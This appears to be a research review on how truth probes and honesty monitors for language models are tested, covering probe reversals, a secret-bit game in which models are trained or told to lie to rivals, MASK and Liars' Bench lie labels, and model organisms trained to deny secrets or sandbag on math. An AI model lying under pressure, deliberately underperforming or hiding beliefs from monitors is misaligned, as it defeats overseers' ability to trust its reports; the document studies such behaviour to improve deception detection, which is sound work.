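| Llama-3.1-8B | Math, films | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, math | 0.572 | 0.566 | 0.567 |
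| Qwen2.5-14B | Math, films | 0.708 | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, math | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math, films | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, math | 0.776 | 0.559 | 0.686 |

All of the scores are above 0.5. The last column matters most for ordinary practice because its probe was fitted only on correctness labels. Its scores range from 0.567 to 0.874, so in every test the probe tended to give a higher rank to the wrong answers that the model endorsed.

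The fourth column is stranger, since Lu built that direction to cancel out self-judgement. One possible explanation, ours rather than Lu's, is that a yes-or-no reply records the model's confidence only coarsely. The model is probably more confident about the right answers it endorses than the wrong ones. Subtracting wrong from right would then leave a difference in confidence, even among answers that all received a "Yes".

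The reversal also occurs within a single kind of question, so a failure to carry over from math to films doesn't fully explain it. When Lu fitted the directions on some questions and tested them on others of the same kind, the correctness direction ranked the conflict cases correctly in only one of eight tests, for Llama-3.1-8B on math. The self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in all eight.

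Lu then applied the directions, without refitting them, to MMLU and the two-option version of TruthfulQA. This time Lu inserted each answer letter in turn as the model's response and asked the same follow-up question. The self-judgement direction again predicted the model's judgement in all 16 combinations of model, training questions and test, with AUROCs from 0.544 to 0.823. The correctness direction had AUROCs below 0.5 for correctness in all 16, although five of these results were compatible with chance.

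#### Controls

Answer length could explain these results, as it did for some hallucination detectors, and so could the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Lu removed the part of each score that these two quantities could predict, and the pattern remained in all eight transfers between math and films. It also remained when Lu compared only conflict cases of similar length, and it was much stronger than with random directions or shuffled labels.

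The directions might also encode only a tendency to say "Yes". Lu tested this on MMLU and TruthfulQA by having the model reply X or Y instead and swapping the meanings of the letters. The same pattern appeared in all 16 combinations, though four were inconclusive because very few right answers had been rejected (as few as four in one test).

The directions contain some information about correctness. Using all four groups, Lu compared answers to the same question to estimate the separate effects of correctness and self-judgement on each score. For Qwen2.5-7B, with directions fitted on math and tested on films, being correct raised an answer's score on the correctness direction by about 0.35 standard deviations, while being endorsed by the model raised it by about 0.85. Self-judgement therefore outweighs correctness in this probe's ranking when the two conflict.

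#### How much this matters

Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the probe is for. If the model has wrongly concluded that 14 × 14 is 197, its activations may contain little evidence of the error for any probe to detect. An experimenter who wants to know what the model believes may even prefer a probe that tracks its opinion. The reversal is a bigger problem for hallucination detection, because such a probe would tend to pass confident errors, which users are least likely to catch.

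Lu's sample contains only questions that a model answers both correctly and incorrectly, and only confident judgements, so it cannot be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. The directions are all differences between averages, and a more flexible probe, or one trained for a particular task, might do better. The study did not test whether any of the directions affects the model's output. A model's "Yes" may also reflect familiarity or fluent wording more than a real check of the answer.

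### Wrong answer keys gather among the conflicts

Errors in the answer key also do the most damage in conflict cases. The following calculation is our own inference, not one from Lu's paper.

Suppose a model correctly judges whether its own answer is true in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random. About 45 of the 50 wrong labels will fall on answers the model judged correctly, so the model and the label will disagree even though the model is right. The other 5 or so will fall on answers the model misjudged. In those cases the wrong label matches the model's wrong judgement, so the model's error doesn't show up as a disagreement.

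| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement right (900) | 855 agreements | 45 spurious conflicts |
| Self-judgement wrong (100) | 95 real conflicts | 5 hidden conflicts |

Of the 140 conflicts the experimenter sees, 45 are spurious. The label error rate is therefore 32% among the cases meant to show what the probe tracks, compared with 5% in the whole set.

A perfect truth probe would agree with the model on all 45, and the experimenter would take this as evidence that the probe tracks self-judgement. If the errors were spread evenly over both kinds of conflict, the probe's AUROC for correctness on the 140 cases would be 0.68 instead of 1. In general, if *c* is the share of answers that the model misjudges and *e* the share of wrong verdicts, then

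spurious share of conflicts = (1 − c)e / [(1 − c)e + c(1 − e)]

Spurious conflicts outnumber real ones whenever *e* is larger than *c*. As a model gets better at judging its own answers, it takes fewer label errors to make the test unreliable.

Wrong keys probably did not produce Lu's reversal. Lu's selection made half of the answers wrong, so conflicts make up 25% to 45% of each sample, far more than in the example. With 5% random errors, only 6% to 16% of the conflicts would be spurious. We estimate from the sizes of the four groups that at least 14% of the verdicts would have to be wrong before a probe that tracked correctness appeared to do the opposite, and about twice that in some samples.

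The true error rate is unknown, and some features of the data raise it. More than half of the math questions come from GSM8K, where Vendrow and colleagues found many faulty questions. Lu also dropped every question that a small model solved in all eight attempts, which tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. But Lu later kept only questions on which the tested model matched the key at least once, which removes many of those with wrong keys.

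Some film questions are known to be ambiguous because they ask who played "Himself" in a film where several people appear as themselves. A model that correctly names one of them is marked wrong if the key lists another. If the model then endorses its answer, that answer falls in the wrong but endorsed group. Lu counted 159 questions with more than one actor in the key. These questions account for 1.4% to 2.4% of the answers in the film samples, too few to explain the reversal.

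### When truth and the requested answer have the same label

Lu's study dealt with confusion between correctness and the model's opinion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines a case where truth coincides with the answer the task calls for. Researchers sometimes train a truth probe on contexts where a model answers honestly, then apply it where the model deceives. A below-chance score there doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because the probe may have learned to follow the answer the task calls for.

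Jayabahu tests this reasoning with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

| User | Secret bit (truth) | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
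| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical. If an experimenter uses only conversations with allies to train one probe to detect the truth and another to detect the requested answer, both are trained on the same examples with the same labels, so the two probes are identical. Testing on more conversations with allies can't show which property they detect.

For rivals, every label in one column is the reverse of the label in the other. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the probe's two scores add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 as a truth probe would score 0.994 as a detector of the requested answer. A probe that detected no relevant information would score about 0.5 on both.

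In the main experiments, the model answers with one of two letters whose meanings change between conversations, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing which letter the model is about to write. Jayabahu trained some models by rewarding them for playing the game well and simply told others to deceive rivals. He then fitted one truth probe on conversations with allies only, and another on conversations with allies and rivals. These are the probes' AUROCs for truth in new conversations with rivals, at the last layer.

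| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

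The first row is the average of three training runs. The Gemma model lied to every rival, and the probe fitted on allies ranked the conversations almost perfectly backwards. The second probe ranked the same activations perfectly, so the secret bit could still be read from them.

The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so their answers to rivals were false about half of the time. This makes them look as if they had only partly learned to deceive. On these models, the probe fitted on allies mostly tracked the truth. Fitting a probe on allies therefore doesn't determine whether it will track the requested answer or another property. Jayabahu tried to predict which probes would reverse, using how often the model lied or how confident its answers were, but neither measure worked across models.

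What the probe follows also depends on the layer. In the Gemma model, the probe fitted on allies tracks the truth in the middle layers and starts to reverse roughly two-thirds of the way through. One natural explanation is that the later layers prepare the model's output, so a probe there may pick up the answer the model is about to give. The experiment can't distinguish that answer from the one the task calls for, because the model always gave rivals the requested answer.

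#### Refitting the probe

A related mistake can occur when an experimenter compares a model's activations under different prompts and trains a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe, fitted under a separate reference wording and left unchanged, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across the variants. Probes refitted on conversations with allies under each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own would suggest that some wordings scramble the model's representation of the truth.

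For one variant, the refitted and unchanged probes were both 100% accurate in held-out conversations with allies. With rivals, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. The model and its activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from the probes. An unchanged probe isn't always better, though. In another version of the game, one scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

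#### What the perfect score leaves open

The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had about 700 training examples, while the other had 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them on equal amounts of training data. The perfect scores therefore show that the bit is readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

More importantly, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit from a prompt that might say queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. For a Gemma model told to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models deceived reliably in this version,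 and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed, so Jayabahu could not repeat the main result.

A probe's ability to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The remedy needs labeled examples of deception, which an experimenter may not have before catching a model deceiving.

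The game is much simpler than real deception, and Jayabahu does not claim that it explains probe failures in other studies. Two other groups have reported average AUROCs of about 0.37 for probes on deceptive or reward-trained models. Cooney and colleagues found that every activation-based detector did much worse on models trained to state the opposite of a hidden belief than on models that lied because of a prompt. Any of these models might have changed how it represents the truth, but a low score can't establish this unless the probe's training data separated truth from the requested answer.

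### A claim of generalizable correctness probes

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that models encode a signal of correctness that carries over between datasets. Their probes were trained only on TriviaQA but still did better than chance on HaluEval and on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. They tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

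The experimenter adds the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trains the probe to detect whether that word is accurate. This is meant to stop the probe from learning surface features such as answer length.

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Each answer appears once with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts the label. Like Jayabahu's remedy, this design includes training cases where the intended property and a plausible substitute for it disagree.

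When the probe was a small neural network, its AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. It outperformed an ordinary probe trained on right and wrong answers in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probe did better for two of the three models, which fits the idea that it had learned patterns specific to that dataset. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

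The design doesn't fully remove surface features. Suppose 70% of a model's long answers are wrong and 70% of its short ones are right. A probe that outputs 1 for a long answer followed by "False" or a short answer followed by "True" will match 70% of the labels without any information about correctness. A neural network can learn this rule, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have.

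Adding "True" or "False" also doesn't separate the model's opinion from the truth. If the model's activations encode whether it considers an answer right, a probe can combine that with the added word and do well wherever the model's opinion is correct.

We can estimate from Lu's data how well a probe would do if it reproduced only the model's own "Yes" or "No". For such a probe,

AUROC = ½ + ½ (share of right answers endorsed − share of wrong answers endorsed)

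On the film questions, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones, which gives a score of 0.72. Scores range from 0.55 to 0.75 over Lu's eight combinations of model and question type, and all the transfer results that Bhandari and colleagues report for their neural network fall within that range. Scores of this size are therefore no evidence against their probes reading self-judgement, but the overlap doesn't show that they do, because the models and questions were different and Lu kept only confident judgements.

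The two studies are therefore compatible. Bhandari and colleagues have good evidence that something related to correctness carries over from one set of questions to another, and Lu's results suggest that much of it could be the model's opinion of its own answer. Bhandari and colleagues did not test their probes on cases where correctness and the model's opinion conflict. Lu tested only simple linear directions, so a neural network trained on the four-way labels could conceivably do better on those cases.

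To find out, an experimenter could ask the three small models to judge their own answers, then compare the probes' scores for answers labelled wrong that the model endorsed with their scores for answers labelled right that it rejected. The labels would need cleaning first, because a program assigned them by approximate string matching, which marks a request for clarification as wrong. On PopQA, where many names are ambiguous, such requests made up 4.0% of Gemma's responses, 15.6% of Qwen's and 21.7% of Llama's. Without this cleaning, the experimenter would count a request that the model endorsed as a reasonable reply as a confident factual error.

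## Why can factual labels not validate an honesty monitor?

An honesty monitor should flag a statement when the model believes it is false, but a factual label only records whether the statement is false. An experimenter who tests the monitor against factual labels will therefore count some honest mistakes as lies and some lies as honest answers.

### Truth, belief and statement

Suppose a model is asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. The correct answer is Canberra, but the model may believe either answer and may give either answer.

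| Model believes | Model says | Factual label | Correct honesty label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | true | honest |
| Canberra | Sydney | false | dishonest |
| Sydney | Sydney | false | honest |
| Sydney | Canberra | true | dishonest |

The third row shows an honest mistake. In the fourth, the model tries to mislead but accidentally tells the truth. An experimenter who treats "false" as "dishonest" mislabels both.

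When there are only two possible answers, the factual label gives the right honesty verdict exactly when the model's belief is true. The share of wrong honesty labels therefore equals the share of questions on which the model is mistaken. (With more answers, a model that believes "Sydney" could say "Melbourne", and the factual label would be right by luck.)

For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 statements of this kind, and 100 of them are lies. Its beliefs are wrong for 10% of the lies and 10% of the honest statements.

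| | Factual label: false | Factual label: true |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 |
| Honest statements | 90 | 810 |

A perfect honesty monitor flags all 100 lies. Scored against the factual labels, it seems to miss half of the 180 "dishonest" statements and raise 10 false alarms. A fact-checker with no information about the model's beliefs would get a perfect score on the same labels.

Factual labels can also mislead researchers who compare models. Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used to train a model had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of its beliefs but −0.60 with its honesty. Someone who measured honesty by factual accuracy would have concluded that larger models are more honest. Part of the negative correlation arose because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, but a weaker negative correlation remained when the researchers excluded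 those cases.

Experimenters often deal with this by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, which removes the last two rows of the first table. The factual labels are then correct honesty labels, but the false answers are exactly the dishonest ones, so the test can't distinguish an honesty monitor from a fact-checker. Jayabahu's conversations with allies had the same limitation, because the requested answer was always true.

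### How MASK infers a belief

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples uses a proposition with a gap to fill, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. A judge model records which version each reply asserts. A reply under pressure is labeled a lie if it contradicts the belief the model states consistently when asked neutrally. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of the examples.

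This comparison doesn't use the true answer, so a wrong reference answer doesn't corrupt the honesty label. That is an advantage over the filtered tests, but the label depends on whether the neutral replies show what the model believed under pressure.

Ren and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. They labeled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of them. This mainly tests whether the judge reads the replies correctly, because the manual labels follow the same procedure for inferring belief. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied in its replies, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

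Self-reports are weaker evidence than they may seem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the experimenter removes all randomness until the final question, the model reaches that question in the same state in every run, yet it may name 7 in one run and 3 in another. The different answers can't reflect different choices made before the question. Similarly, a model's later report that it lied doesn't establish what it believed at the time.

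Some models also describe themselves inaccurately. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B about its goals and training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including by claiming to have a hidden objective.

A MASK label can also miss a lie because it covers only one proposition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example in which a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about its rodents. The model admits that they do, but invents reassuring details about where the rodents are and about a pest control company. MASK labels the reply honest because the proposition was only whether the staff knew. A judge that read the whole conversation called the reply deceptive, and such a judge often disagreed with MASK's labels. Smith and colleagues accept that this matters less when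 comparing how often different models lie, which is what MASK was designed for. It matters more when a researcher uses the labels to score a monitor on individual replies.

### Conditioned response or strategy?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus mainly on *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers can't yet show that a detector works on strategic deception because they don't have examples they can label with confidence.

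One difficulty is that apparently deceptive behavior can be a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. To find out, an observer could check whether the dog changes its behavior when the owner is clearly skeptical.

A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice presents the same problem. Its answers to her are false, and it can answer other people correctly, but it may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. The transcript would look the same if it were, so an experimenter would have to vary the situation, including what the listener already knows, and see how the model's behavior changes.

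Inferring beliefs from behavior is easier with animals because we usually have a good idea of what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and a plain conversation includes no actions to compare with the model's words. Models that operate software provide better evidence because they may do one thing and report another, although Smith and colleagues warn that such cases also have more possible explanations.

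### Role-play or deceit?

Researchers often get models to lie by placing them in a story. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which contradicted the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Its reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention and a bead of "adrenaline" that did not show on its face. MASK would label the reply "dishonest", but the model may have been writing fiction, as a novelist does without deceiving anyone.

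To test how realistic these scenarios seemed, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models system prompts and asked whether they would be likely to encounter them in deployment. As a control, they used prompts that developers had written for their applications. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the control prompts. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, which it rarely did for the control prompts.

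This suggests role-play but is not strong evidence of it. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the question prompts the model to consider whether the scenario is artificial, which it might not have done while answering the President. A model could also correctly judge a situation to be rare and still treat it as real.

Their example from an early version of the Harm Pressure test in Liars' Bench, a collection of model lies, is more convincing. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims that a correct answer will help make a bioweapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then added that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A label based on the letter alone would be "deceptive", although the model had openly explained the wrong answer. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the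 instruction to give a letter, or it may have tried to deceive the user but failed to hide it. A later version of the test uses a less heavy-handed prompt.

### When a prompt changes what the model believes

A model might also say something false because the prompt has convinced it that the statement is true. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then asked it to stop role-playing and describe itself. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and usually returned to its real identity only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after prompts resembling jailbreaks. In the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always made it identify itself as Gemini.

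Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, but an experimenter who compared it with Gemini's answer under a neutral prompt would label it a lie.

Perhaps Gemini was only following its system prompt. Smith and colleagues think this is unlikely because the effect disappeared when they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" or chose an obviously fictional character. That control is useful, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because a chatbot sold under another company's brand name may treat the name as a standing instruction. A request to stop role-playing would not cancel that instruction, since nothing in the prompt described it as role-play.

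In other cases, the model's beliefs seem to change very little. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models speaking as historical figures, such as Darwin, and asserting things people of the time believed, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". It measured the change with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B after three kinds of training. The last column shows how often the model stood by a false claim when told that many experts disagreed.

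| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row uses a different set of false claims, mostly about harmful subjects, and its probe figure is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Prompting alone also made the models speak in character with little change in their internal representation of truth. These results suggest that many false statements in role-play are known falsehoods, and that deeper training can bring a model closer to believing them. They don't contradict the Qwen result, because the study tested beliefs about the world, not about the model's own identity. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement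 sounds.

### Labeling known falsehoods

One proposed remedy is to ignore intent and label any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception, and a detector for them could still catch many deceptive models. Smith and colleagues object that the labels would still depend on belief. A model may produce a falsehood by reflex, a prompt may have changed what it believes, and it's unclear whether a line of fiction should count as false.

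Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, takes this approach. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) and *Beyond Liars' Bench* describe the labeling rules for several of these datasets.

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | Evidence of belief |
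|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A wrong answer after an instruction to deceive | The model otherwise answers correctly |
| Convincing game | A claim about itself that the model has been told to make convincing | It normally describes itself differently |
| Harm-pressure choice | A changed answer to a hazardous question | Its answer under neutral conditions |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | A denial that it knows a hazardous answer | It has shown that it knows the answer |
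| Gender Secret | A denial that it knows the user's gender | It uses that knowledge in other tests |

In every row, the evidence comes from a different conversation. Cooney and colleagues point out that Liars' Bench counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, but their own definition requires the model to know it is lying when it makes the statement. The convincing game inspired the Qwen case, which is a particular concern for that game. But the game tells the model to convince someone, which makes the pretense clearer than it would be if the model simply stated that it was Qwen.

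The knowledge reports show why a fact-checker can't supply these labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They differ only in whether the model knew the answer. However, 125 of this model's 139 lies in the dataset are denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags every denial reaches an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also test their detectors on the identical replies alone.

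Errors in factual labels can still affect these datasets. The harm-pressure questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the WMDP answer key, and it flagged about 30% of the questions as having a wrong answer, several possible answers or none. In the harm-pressure choice data for Llama-3.3-70B, the checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of the items labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies.

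A wrong answer key doesn't necessarily make the label "lie" wrong, because the model may still have contradicted its own belief. But a model may change its answer to a confusing question because it is unsure, which would help explain why doubtful questions are more common among the supposed lies. Cooney and colleagues are uncertain how much this affects detectors' scores.

#### Beliefs taken from the conversation

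Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid most questions about what individual models believe by training their monitors on *contextual falsehoods*, which contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant then says it passed, the transcript alone is enough to label the statement false. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 such transcripts, including many that the tested models did not write. Labeling this way assumes that any competent model would believe the evidence in the conversation. That assumption is reasonable for a test result but less so for an implausible claim, which a model may read without accepting.

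They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a comparison with Claude Fable 5's verdicts. The labels and the verdicts used similar definitions of a contextual falsehood, so the estimate would not reveal a fault in the definition.

Other tests required evidence about a particular model. In one, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that changed its answer. The hint might also have changed the model's belief about the correct answer, so they asked whether it would have given the new answer without the hint. That question has a definite answer whether or not the belief changed.

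Another of their tests uses 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. An answer counts as deceptive if a judge is more than 90% confident that it contains a falsehood. Because this label is factual, it would count an honest mistake as deception if a model had learned the official account and believed it. Each tested model gave both true and false answers, which suggests that it knew at least some of the facts, but this is weaker evidence than asking about each belief separately would provide.

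### Using written reasoning as the label

If a model writes in its chain of thought that it will mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider labeling from such statements sound for current models but incomplete. If every example of deception includes a written plan, a monitor may learn to recognize the plan, and the test can't establish whether it would detect deception without one. Labeling a model honest because it wrote no plan would also mislabel any deception it did not write out.

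Cooney and colleagues encountered part of this problem. They trained models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender, and kept only the lies for which the chain of thought showed the relevant belief. A judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, while the median scores of the other three detectors were between 0.50 and 0.65. The researchers attribute part of the judge's lead to this selection, which removed the lies it would have found hardest.

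Any method of verifying belief has a version of this problem. An experimenter can label a statement a lie only after detecting that the model believes otherwise, so the test leaves out any lie that available methods can't identify. These lies may also be the hardest for a monitor to detect.

### Training models to deceive

Researchers can also train models, called *model organisms*, to have a secret and deny it. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this approach, but concluded that researchers still need to check what a model believes even when they know how it was trained. For example, training a model on documents that treat an invented fact as true sometimes fails to make the model believe it, especially if the fact is implausible. And the better a model has learned to deny its secret, the harder it is to verify that it has one.

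Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found that the makers of three had tested only behavior. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). The strongest evidence was for models that supposedly knew the user's gender, because that secret should also affect tasks that never mention gender. In French, for instance, a woman writes "I went" as "je suis allée" and a man writes "je suis allé".

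Cooney and colleagues tested several such models on new tasks of this kind. An earlier model trained to believe that the user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench model trained to believe that the user was male assumed so in 49% of cases. Cooney and colleagues' own models assumed the gender they were trained to believe in 60% and 78% of cases, depending on the base model. A rate below 100% doesn't prove that the belief is missing, because a model can complete many of these tasks without using it.

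A belief may pass such tests and still be absent when the model denies it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to underperform on math questions in English, and these models reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested a probe on one of these models, using only denials that a monitor reading the chain of thought had identified as lies. With the reasoning removed, the probe's AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. They argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed it had the goal when asked without an example.

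They may be right, but the example could also have made an existing belief easier to detect. If researchers question the labels only when their monitor does badly, they will tend to overestimate how well it works.

Smith and colleagues suggest one test that avoids labeling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector has provided useful information. But the detector might only have learned which role tends to involve lying, so the researchers would need to test it on other games.

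## How can an experimenter tell a failing monitor from a failing label?

A mismatch between monitor and label doesn't show which is at fault, because any test of the monitor also depends on the label being right and recording the intended property.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist always tests a group of hypotheses together, and that when a prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and this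 time the theory was wrong. Similarly, a researcher who blames the labels for a monitor's bad score may be right, or the monitor may be at fault.

Astronomers settled the first case by seeing Neptune through a telescope, which gave them evidence independent of the orbit of Uranus. An experimenter needs a similarly independent check on the labels, but that check may need checking too. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the "experimenters' regress". His example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who in 1969 claimed to have detected about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day with a large aluminum bar. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter, reports that six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticized all six, and some of his own critics found fault with five of them. Physicists could not tell whether a detector was good without knowing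 what it should detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

Some of Weber's critics calibrated their bars with electrostatic pulses, which suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a different signal from the one the experiment is meant to detect. It still relies on assumptions, but physicists can revise them in light of later results. Collins points out that one can dispute whether the substitute signal resembles the real one, and that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by disputing this. Another researcher did object that a pulse acts on one end of the bar while a gravitational wave acts on all of it.

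Almassi (2009), in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, argues that the experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but that physicists also had good reasons to trust some experimenters more than others. A labeler's record on questions with known answers is a similar reason to trust or doubt their labels, as long as those questions resemble the disputed ones.

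### A working procedure

The following six steps separate most of the possible causes of a bad score.

1. Before running the monitor, write down the property that the labels should record.
2. Mix *known-answer items*, whose answers are fixed by construction or proof, into the material for both the labelers and the monitor.
3. Have new labelers judge the items on which monitor and label disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Hide the original label and the monitor's verdict.
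4. Record the evidence for each new label, and the date.
5. Allow "ambiguous" as a verdict.
6. Report the monitor's score under each defensible set of labels.

Step 1 deals with mismatches in which the monitor and the label are both correct but answer different questions, as when the monitor judges whether a claim is true and the label records whether a reference text supports it. It also stops an experimenter from choosing whichever definition favors the monitor. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives similar advice to companies that want to sell medical tests. If they have to construct their own standard for who has a disease, it recommends doing so independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

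Known-answer items can be arithmetic statements, or passages in which the experimenter has planted a contradiction. If the monitor fails on many of them, bad labels can't be the explanation. If the labelers fail, their other labels are suspect too. A good result is weaker evidence, because a labeler who gets 100 such items right could still have an error rate of about 3% on items of the same kind, and a much higher one on harder items. The known-answer items should therefore match the others in length, topic and difficulty, and labelers shouldn't be able to recognize them. For a truth probe, they should include cases where the truth conflicts with the model's opinion, like those in Lu's study.

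Hiding the earlier verdicts in step 3 prevents the new labelers from deferring to them. The random sample is just as important. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited a language model that labeled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Blind readers of 650 postings found 73 remote jobs that the model had missed and 14 that it had wrongly flagged. After adjusting for how the postings were sampled, the study estimated that the misses caused 91% of the bias in its results (with a 90% interval from 57% to 99%). An audit of flagged postings alone would have overlooked all of the misses. The readers also found that most of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly flagged, judging by the employer's own entry, were in fact remote.

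A random sample also shows how strict the new labeler is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for label errors in HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies, each pair labeled with the reply a person preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new labeler, judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the items the paper's method flagged and in 18.4% of randomly chosen items. Without the second figure, a reader might credit the method for the full 31.5%, including errors that Gemini would also have reported in a random sample.

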